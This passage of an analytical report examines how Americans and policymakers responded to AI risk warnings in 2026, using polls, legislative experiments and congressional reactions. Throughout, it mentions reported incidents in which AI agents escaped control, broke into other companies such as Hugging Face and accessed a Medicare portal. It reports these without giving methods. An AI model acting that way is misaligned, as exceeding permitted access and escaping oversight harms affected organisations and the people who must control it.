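The events of 2026 came closer together. OpenAI disclosed during the summer that its agents had escaped, and at the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had reached outside organisations during tests. On 12 September, days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to control the pace of its progress. Altman and Musk also spoke in favour of slowing down. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

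Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico between the day after Amodei's essay and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who called it "almost certain" and 20% who called the risk significant. Given two options, 48% said AI was already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits.

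Politico also asked whether AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say, a question pollsters rarely ask. About half of Americans thought they do. Another 26% held the view, popular with commentators and with Altman, that the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Respondents had little opportunity to say that a warning can be both sincere and good for sales.

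CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. People were hopeful about scientific advances but more pessimistic than optimistic overall. Most wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September measured whether the warnings had reached the public. Of its 1,277 respondents, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but even a much lower figure would be a large audience. Among respondents, 55% thought a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% thought it would be a bad thing. Despite the companies' calls for a slowdown, 73% worried that they had not gone far enough to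 prevent serious harm to society.

Quinnipiac then polled 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Polling ended a day before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, so the results cannot reflect reactions to it. Of those polled, 38% were very concerned about human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned, for a total of 73%. Quinnipiac University reports that 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all.

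Those figures allow a small calculation. Even if concern and distrust overlapped as little as possible, at least

73 + 74 − 100 = 47%

of respondents must have been concerned about survival and also had little or no trust in the leaders. Nearly half the public, at a minimum, therefore agreed with the companies' gravest claim while thinking poorly of the people who run them.

By the same reasoning, if about 50% thought the leaders' warnings were genuine and 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders, at least 24% held both opinions. This inference is less secure because it combines two samples taken more than a week apart, and respondents may have had different leaders in mind. But the two opinions are compatible, since a person can believe that an executive is frightened of his own product and still doubt that he cares enough about the public to stop selling it.

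When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, as they did in the summer's incidents.

### The polls of October

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs and 33% that it would cause human extinction. The summer's disclosures should have affected views on hacking most, so its place at the top of the poll's list of harms may reflect them. The evidence would be much stronger if the same pollsters had also asked in the spring.

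Respondents to the poll also viewed AI's effect on society more negatively than its effect on themselves. 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, but respondents split almost evenly on whether it was good or bad for them personally.

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found in the same month that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

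### How far opinion moved

The polls described so far can show a change only if the same question was asked earlier, as a few pollsters have done. The table shows the most relevant comparisons, including two from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that cover the year before the incidents and one from Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

| Pollster and opinion | Earlier | Later | Change in points |
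|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | +11 |
| Quinnipiac: AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | +14 |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3 |
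| Navigator: unfavourable view of AI | 51% (September 2026) | 45% (October 2026) | −6 |

The Reuters/Ipsos rise got some attention because 39% was the highest figure since the pollsters began asking in March. It may be chance. When two separate samples each produce a percentage, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a gap produced by luck alone, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

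Here p₁ is 0.36, p₂ is 0.39 and n₂ is 1,277. If the August sample was about the same size, this gives

√((0.36 × 0.64 + 0.39 × 0.61)/1,277) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. The three-point rise is about 1.6 times that. If opinion had not changed at all, luck would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in nine. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance.

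The published percentages are also rounded, so a rise from 36.4% to 38.6% and one from 35.6% to 39.4% would both appear as 36% to 39%, though the second is nearly twice as large. Reuters/Ipsos would need about 4,100 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of three points.

A record high also isn't strong evidence that opinion changed. If the pollsters had asked every month from March to September and opinion had never changed, the last of the seven readings would still be the highest one time in seven by chance.

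The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed between March and September. Allowing for sampling error in both polls, the true change was probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three. That range allows for a modest effect but excludes another rise like the previous year's 11 points. Most of what persuaded so many Americans that AI would do them more harm than good happened before the first break-in by an AI agent.

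In June 2026, 9% of Americans told Pew Research Center they were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, the lowest share since Pew first asked in 2021, according to Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It*. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes toward AI became less positive in 2026, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement.

Navigator's result fits least well with the idea that the autumn's warnings turned people against AI. Between its September survey and its survey of 1 to 5 October, favourable views rose from 42% to 46% and unfavourable views fell from 51% to 45%. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, the fall in unfavourable views would be about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is a less convincing explanation than it is for the Reuters/Ipsos rise.

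Negative opinion rose slightly in one of the three autumn comparisons, fell slightly in another and fell by more in the third. I would not conclude from this that the warnings failed, because all three questions are about AI in general.

A person could come to believe that AI might one day escape human control and still expect it to be useful to her this year. None of the three questions measured belief in a particular risk claim or trust in AI companies.

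### Whether trust in developers changed

No March figure is comparable to the 74% with little or no trust in AI company leaders, because Quinnipiac's trust question that month was about AI-generated information. The closest earlier question about developers was whether the people or organisations leading AI development represented the respondent's interests.

| Who leads AI development? | April 2025 | March 2026 |
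|---|---|---|
| People or organisations that represent my interests | 5% | 5% |
| People or organisations that do not | 37% | 47% |
| I don't know enough to say | 54% | 46% |

Almost all of the change was a shift in answers from "don't know" to "do not". Over the same year, the share who felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI went from 47% to 45%. People didn't feel better informed about AI, but more of them felt able to judge those in charge of it, and on balance their judgment was negative. This fits the trust account better than the knowledge account, though self-rated knowledge is a poor guide to what people know, and the question about those in charge could include governments as well as companies.

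Trust in AI's output and opinions of AI's leaders diverged. Trust in the output did not change, and the share of people using AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, according to Quinnipiac University. The share who thought AI's leaders did not represent them rose by ten points.

Questions about "AI companies" also group all the companies together. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults which AI tools they had heard of, and 90% recognised ChatGPT but only 51% recognised Claude, Anthropic's model. Many Americans therefore could not have had a settled opinion of Anthropic when its chief executive called for a slowdown. They probably blamed or credited the industry for the warning, if they blamed or credited anyone.

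A pollster could ask about trust in each company separately, but would need a large sample. In a poll of 1,200 people, about 610 would have heard of Claude. Trust among those people would have to differ by nearly six percentage points between two such polls before the change could be distinguished from chance.

Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports an August survey in which 55% of 1,000 adults, and 72% of daily users, said that slowing down would increase their trust in AI models. Respondents were guessing how they would react to a hypothetical event, the sample was not drawn at random, and the question was about trust in the products rather than the companies. But slowing down is an action, and a company gives up more by doing it than by publishing an essay. OpenAI did something similar six weeks later when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Asking daily users the same questions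 before and after that news, plus one about trust in OpenAI, would have tested the prediction.

### Warnings, incidents, jobs and politics

Even a large and certain change in opinion would not tell us what caused it. The change between two polls is a sum:

observed change = warnings + incidents + jobs + politics + everything else + sampling error.

Each pair of polls measures only the total change in opinion. Unfavourable views fell by six points in Navigator's polls, but the warnings could have had no effect while something else improved opinion, or they could equally have raised unfavourable views by four points while other news lowered them by ten.

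Warnings and incidents are especially hard to separate because the same piece of news often contained both. When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked another company, it was warning the public about AI agents and admitting that it had lost control of its own. A reader who lost trust in OpenAI after the disclosure may have been reacting to the break-in, the delay in noticing it, or the announcement itself. The effect of the May 2023 statements is easier to isolate because no comparable accident accompanied them, but those statements lack a baseline.

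Fear for jobs was growing at the same time. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose 14 points, more than any other worry in the table of trends. Tech Trenches reports that, by the end of October 2026, American employers had cited AI as the reason for 121,401 job cuts that year, about one in five. But they cited it for only 1,265 in October, the lowest monthly total of the year. If fewer headlines about layoffs made people feel better about AI in the autumn, that could have hidden the effect of the warnings.

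Opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans can completely hide an effect in overall poll figures. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, so overall confidence stayed at 46%.

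By the autumn of 2026, President Trump was calling the warnings a hoax, and 40% of Democrats but only 24% of Republicans told ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that the risk of extinction was high. The cultural explanation predicts this partisan division, which Palm and colleagues did not find in May 2024. However, Rutgers found that majorities of both parties, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans, wanted strict regulation of AI.

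The midterm elections of 3 November gave both parties a reason to talk about AI throughout these weeks. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who support stricter limits on AI. Johnson's *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (2026) presented distrust of AI company leaders as an election issue. Voters who heard in September that AI companies were dangerous may have heard it from a candidate.

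Reuters/Ipsos could have compared the 69% who had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown with the rest, but that would not isolate the effect of the calls, since people who follow such news probably cared about AI already. Questioning the same individuals several times would be more convincing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey is a useful starting point. The center asked 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July the same core questions about AI. Another round in the autumn would show how opinion changed after the warnings. If the researchers also asked what people had heard, and from whom, they could see whether trust fell most among people who knew about the break-ins or those who knew only about the warnings.

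### Why 2023 and 2026 do not make a trend

Comparing polls from 2023 with polls from 2026 can mislead readers about how much opinion changed, as it does with the questions about extinction.

| Poll | What people were asked to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute/YouGov, July 2023 | Whether AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | About 75% said yes |
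| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds said at least moderate; 37% said significant or almost certain |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned; 38% very concerned |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | How high the risk of human extinction is from the growth of AI | 33% said high |

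Compared with the 2023 figure, Quinnipiac's 73% would mean that belief in the danger had hardly changed, while ABC News's 33% would mean that it had fallen by more than half. These polls were taken only weeks apart in autumn 2026, so the difference between them must come mostly from the wording. People are much readier to say they are "somewhat concerned" about a possibility than to call it a high risk.

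The stronger answers are more consistent across the three polls from 2026, in which 37% saw a significant or near-certain risk, 38% were very concerned and 33% saw a high risk. So roughly a third of Americans seem to have taken the danger of extinction very seriously that autumn. The 2023 question had no such category, so it can't show whether the share had grown.

Questions about slowing down have the same problem. In July 2023, 72% preferred to slow AI development, and in August 2026, 72% told Just Capital that they supported a pause or slowdown. The match is probably a coincidence, since support in September 2026 alone ranged from 48% for a pause in Politico's poll to 77% for stopping and slowing down, two separate options combined, in Quinnipiac's. The 2023 survey also covered voters, while the others covered all adults.

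Polls by different organisations are hard to compare even when their questions are worded similarly. An Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026 found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in October was 64%. Differences in how the two organisations recruit and question people could account for the whole seven-point gap, so it is not good evidence that people became less worried about the speed of AI over a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies.

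In 2023, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and in 2026, 74% of adults had little or no trust in AI company leaders. These are the figures on trust in developers most likely to be wrongly compared. They answer different questions, since a voter can have some trust in an executive and still not want him to write his own rules. The lower figure in 2026 is therefore not evidence that the companies regained trust during their most accident-prone year. If YouGov repeats its November 2026 question about how trustworthy the leaders of major AI companies are, with the same wording and the same kind of sample, researchers will at least have a baseline for measuring changes in trust after later disclosures.

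## How policymakers respond to information about AI risk

Developers, researchers and campaigners also take their warnings directly to lawmakers, who have more power than the public to act on them. A lawmaker may believe a risk claim, trust the company that makes it, or act on it, and any of these can happen without the others. For example, a senator might believe that AI agents could escape human control and think the companies reckless, but still not act because an election is six weeks away.

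### An experiment on state legislators

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each legislator received one of six emails, chosen at random. The emails told a story, offered expert information, or only described the think tank, and each type had one version about technological competition and another about ethics. The competition story was about the rivalry between the US and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

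The researchers counted the offices that clicked on a link, registered for a webinar about AI, or attended one. Compared with the plain description of the think tank, expert information increased this engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. The researchers' later article for a general audience, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), gives the increase for stories as 30%.

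These are relative increases. If 10% of offices had responded to the plain email, 12.8% would have responded to expert information and 13.4% to a story. With about 2,400 offices receiving each kind of email, chance alone would typically produce a larger gap, of about one percentage point, so the experiment gives no reason to think stories work better than facts. Ethics and competition attracted equal attention. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, and so did legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

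A click shows that someone paid attention to an email, but not whether they believed the information or trusted the sender. An aide might open a link because the story is alarming, because she doubts it, or because her boss sits on a technology committee. *Which information do politicians pay attention to* describes a similar experiment, in which researchers emailed election candidates a report on climate change or public schools and also used clicks to measure attention. All of Schiff and Schiff's emails came from the same think tank, so their results can't show whether legislators would have paid less attention to emails from an AI company.

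Getting policymakers' attention may not win their support. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories can reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. A story that gets a legislator to open an email could still make her less willing to vote for the sender's proposal.

The political scientist Adam Zelizer used a design that comes closer to measuring action. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes meeting about 75 legislators in a southern state and briefing each on four bills picked at random from a list of 16. He could then compare the legislators' positions on bills he had explained with their positions on bills he had not. A similar study of AI bills could vary who gives the briefing and then ask legislators how much they trust that person.

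### What officials say in surveys

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials of counties, towns and townships in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 504 in 2023, after it did.

| Opinion of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
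| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

If the two groups were random samples, the 18-point rise in support for regulation is about six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the parties also halved, from 32 points to 16. Under the cultural explanation, the gap should widen once AI becomes a partisan issue, so the narrowing suggests that AI had not become one by then.

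The second survey took place in May and June 2023, the same weeks that Altman testified to the Senate and AI executives signed the statement on extinction. Some officials may have been reacting to those warnings, but many had also had six months to try ChatGPT or read about it. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences.

Of the officials, 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not. If Siegrist and Cvetkovich are right that people rely on trust when they lack knowledge, these officials should depend heavily on their advisers. Senators have a similar problem. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that their offices can use chatbots but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate. Access would help senators judge claims about what the tools can do, but they would learn little from briefly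 using an AI agent about whether its developer can keep it under control.

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, asked state legislators in 2021 and 2022 to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them about AI. The groups included private companies, academic researchers and the federal government. Republicans ranked companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Both parties on average ranked academics second on AI's ethical and social effects.

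A legislator may want to hear from a company without trusting it, because it employs people in her district or because a bill would affect it. When the researchers asked how AI should be governed, only 8% of Republicans chose self-regulation by industry, and apparently no Democrats did. Many Republicans therefore thought companies were worth hearing from but did not want them to regulate themselves.

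Only 129 legislative offices answered, about 2% of those the researchers invited, and the 8% is about seven people. The legislators who replied may have been unusually interested in AI. The researchers ran the survey before ChatGPT's release and asked about private companies in general, so the results don't measure how legislators now regard OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Acting without agreement

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four state laws on AI came about. One of them, passed in Idaho in 2019, regulated the software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. The first version of the bill required proof that the software was free of bias. Some legislators denied that there was any bias, and a representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers called the problem theoretical. The sponsor then dropped that requirement but kept the one to make the software's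 documents public, and the bill passed unanimously.

Legislators who disagreed about the risk claim could still agree that outsiders should be able to check it. One of the bill's main supporters was the American Bail Coalition, a trade association for bail insurers, which lose business when courts release people without bail. Even if Sacks is right that Anthropic wants rules that suit itself, a self-interested speaker can still persuade lawmakers to ask for evidence.

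Two votes in Colorado fit the trust explanation better. In 2021 a bill on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote after insurers opposed it, consumer and civil rights groups supported it, and no academics testified. The next year six academics spoke or submitted testimony in favour of a bill limiting facial recognition, which won more Republican votes. The academics may have reassured Republicans, but the second bill restricted police and schools rather than private insurers, so Republicans had other reasons to treat it differently.

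### What members of Congress did with the warnings

In April 2026 a House subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos. According to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), many members worried openly about the announcement. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, expressed distrust of Congress rather than the developers, saying he had no faith that it would put sensible safeguards in place. Eric Burlison, another Republican, praised the industry and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

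By June the companies were asking Congress for federal rules. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that Altman met leaders of both parties to promote OpenAI's plan, which included mandatory review of new models. Asked whether a bill could pass that year, Senator Maria Cantwell replied, "It's June." Members of both parties had reservations about working with the industry at all.

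Policymakers responded to the September warnings with much stronger language. Mediafax's *Majoritatea americanilor ce suspendarea dezvoltării IA* reports that after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk from AI catastrophic and recalled that Musk had once told him the chance of AI destroying humanity was 10–20%. Cruz was repeating a developer's own estimate, which suggests that he gave it some weight. Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House, accepted that the danger was real and blamed the companies for it, saying that they were rushing ahead even though safety researchers were resigning and powerful models were getting out of laboratories.

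Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania made the same inference more explicitly after the chief executives called for a slowdown. He said their comments should alert the president and Congress to the need for regulation, and that AI's development "should not be steered exclusively by private entities", especially when their own leaders were asking for restraint. Senator Ruben Gallego compared the executives to Dr Frankenstein asking for help because his monster was escaping. Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails* (2026) quotes both men.

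Shapiro found the warning more credible because the executives were candid, but he did not think their candour made the companies fit to manage the danger alone. Like the voters polled in 2023, he could believe this and still think the executives were completely honest.

A group of House Democrats led by Sam Liccardo had already written to the Speaker, Mike Johnson, asking him to keep the House in session until it advanced safeguards. The proposals they mentioned would require very different amounts of trust in developers. A "kill switch" requirement and mandatory evaluation of new models would be useful even if the companies were dishonest. An antitrust exemption to let companies cooperate on safety would depend much more on their good faith, because competitors allowed to coordinate on safety could also coordinate on prices.

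Johnson opposed an emergency session, arguing that hasty regulation would lose the AI race with China. His argument doesn't show whether he believed the warnings, since someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous might be even more anxious that China not develop it first. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) and *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) both report that lawmakers were divided, and Touchberry found divisions within and between the parties.

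### Hinton's closed briefing

On 16 September, Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing for members of Congress with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the breach at Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Hinton won a Nobel prize in 2024 for work that underlies modern AI. He had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers, so he had no AI company to promote.

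Hinton said lawmakers had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that he told reporters AI was now designing better AI and that development had to slow down. Ted Lieu, a Democrat in the House, agreed that people must control AI. Sanders thought his colleagues felt a growing urgency, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. The House then left for the election recess, and regulation remained stalled in the Senate.

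It is hard to credit the briefing with changing anyone's mind. Lieu had also responded to Coxon's resignation by calling for a law that would let the government shut AI down in an emergency. Lawmakers who accept an invitation to such a briefing probably already take the subject seriously. The same difficulty applies to campaigners' briefings for British members of parliament.

In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) object to closed meetings because the press and public can't assess what speakers claim. They point to nine private forums that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised in 2023, where technology executives had unusual access to senators. The resulting report emphasised funding for AI, and several bipartisan bills failed. Hickok and Rotenberg think secrecy contributed because the public did not understand why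 action was needed.

The case for open hearings is strong, but closed meetings are a less certain explanation for the failed bills. Hickok herself testified at a public House hearing in March 2023, and Altman testified publicly that May, but neither appearance led to a comprehensive law. A closed meeting may also encourage a company to admit problems that it would not mention in front of reporters, though outsiders then cannot compare what the company told senators with what it told investors.

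### The developers at the Security Council

A week later, on 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council alongside Bengio and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger humanity. He asked for an agreement not to use AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports. According to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026), he also warned that anyone who claims to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief to justify almost anything.

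Bengio agreed with the executives about the danger but disagreed about their responsibility for it. In Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, he urges citizens and governments to reject the companies' claim that they are "trapped in a race", because the race results from choices the companies made. Outsiders were divided over the same question when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. If competition leaves the companies no choice, a government can think them trustworthy and still regulate them so that none has to fear falling behind. If Bengio is right, the companies' conduct is a reason to trust them less.

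The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). His statement could express distrust of those companies, but it also agrees with what Altman had just told the Council. France and China called for stronger regulation too. The United States opposed a global regulator and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing good practice.

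Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington the next day. Their governments had been talking about a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents before the executives spoke, so the timing is poor evidence that the briefing led to those talks.

### A voluntary accord

The day before the Security Council met, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI rather than rein it in, but would watch it closely through the Department of Justice. On 29 September he met AI executives at the White House, where their companies signed a voluntary safety accord. Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

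Unlike Shapiro, who believed the executives' warning and did not want them to manage the risk alone, Trump dismissed such warnings as a hoax but accepted a form of oversight that relies heavily on the companies choosing to keep voluntary promises. The table compares five responses from that month.

| Policymaker | View of the warnings | View of developers' role | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro | Took them as an urgent alarm | Private companies should not steer AI alone | Called on the president and Congress to regulate |
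| Trahan | Accepted that the danger was real | Companies were rushing ahead despite it | Called on Congress to act |
| Miliband | Saw a need to protect the public | Companies could not be left to do it | Promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency |
| Johnson | Unclear | Unclear | Resisted an emergency session |
| Trump | Called them a hoax | Companies could make voluntary commitments | Backed the accord |

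The accord does not prove that Trump trusted the companies. With an election five weeks away, he may have wanted to appear to respond without slowing them down. Actions are generally a poor guide to trust, because a politician can choose light regulation out of confidence in an industry, dislike of regulation or fear of China.

The executives' requests for public oversight also did not satisfy their critics. On 6 October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) described Democrats' continuing effort to get answers from the administration about its plans for AI. Voters and legislators can't judge whether a secret arrangement deserves their trust.

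### Late notice and investigations

A government that learns of an accident late has reason to think less of the company for the delay as well as the accident, because the company can choose when to report. An Australian inquiry has taken up OpenAI's delay in reporting that one of its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a company is candid. A candid company would report an accident promptly 80% of the time, and one that is not candid would do so 30% of the time. Prompt notice raises the official's belief in the company's candour to

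(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

Late notice lowers it to

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.22.

The accident is the same in both cases, so a company that discloses everything can still lose trust if it does so late.

But the company may have been late because it did not know about the incident, as OpenAI at first did not in the Hugging Face case. If poor monitoring makes even a candid company late 60% of the time, late notice lowers the official's estimate of the probability that the company is candid only from 0.50 to 0.46. She should instead think less of its competence. An inquiry can distinguish poor monitoring from a lack of candour by establishing when the company's staff first knew.

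Amodei's proposal to require incident reports would inform governments sooner. It would do less to build trust, because reporting promptly to avoid a penalty is weak evidence of a company's honesty.

In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. A lawmaker can investigate without believing that AI might cause extinction, and has most reason to do so when he doubts the company's account of what happened. But Semafor had described Hawley in June, before the breach, as reluctant to give AI firms anything resembling a win, so his investigation is weak evidence that the breach or the way OpenAI disclosed it caused his distrust.

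### What prominent cases leave out

The reactions described here come from a dozen of the 535 members of Congress, about 2%. Journalists quoted them because they said something striking or held an important office. A member who read about Hinton's briefing and gave it no further attention would not appear in the news, so these cases can't show how common any response was.

This evidence also can't show what caused a response. In September, lawmakers heard from Coxon, the chief executives, Hinton and their own voters within a few weeks. Sanders supported his call for action by citing a poll in which Americans wanted development paused until there were safety standards. Hickok and Rotenberg report that more than half of voters in the midterm elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. A politician could have spoken about AI mainly because her voters were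 worried, whatever she thought of the evidence.

Policymakers' public statements may also differ from their private beliefs. A candidate may attack AI companies during a campaign despite trusting them, or praise them in the hope of getting a data centre in the district.

A new version of Schiff and Schiff's experiment could avoid several of these problems. Researchers could send every state legislator the same warning and vary only whether it came from an AI company, a university or a former employee. If 10% of offices responded to one sender, researchers with about 2,400 legislators in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 2.5 percentage points between two senders' response rates. Some weeks later, they could send a short survey to find out whether legislators believed the warning, whether they trusted the sender and which bills they supported. However,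 a 2% response rate would leave fewer than 50 answers in each group.
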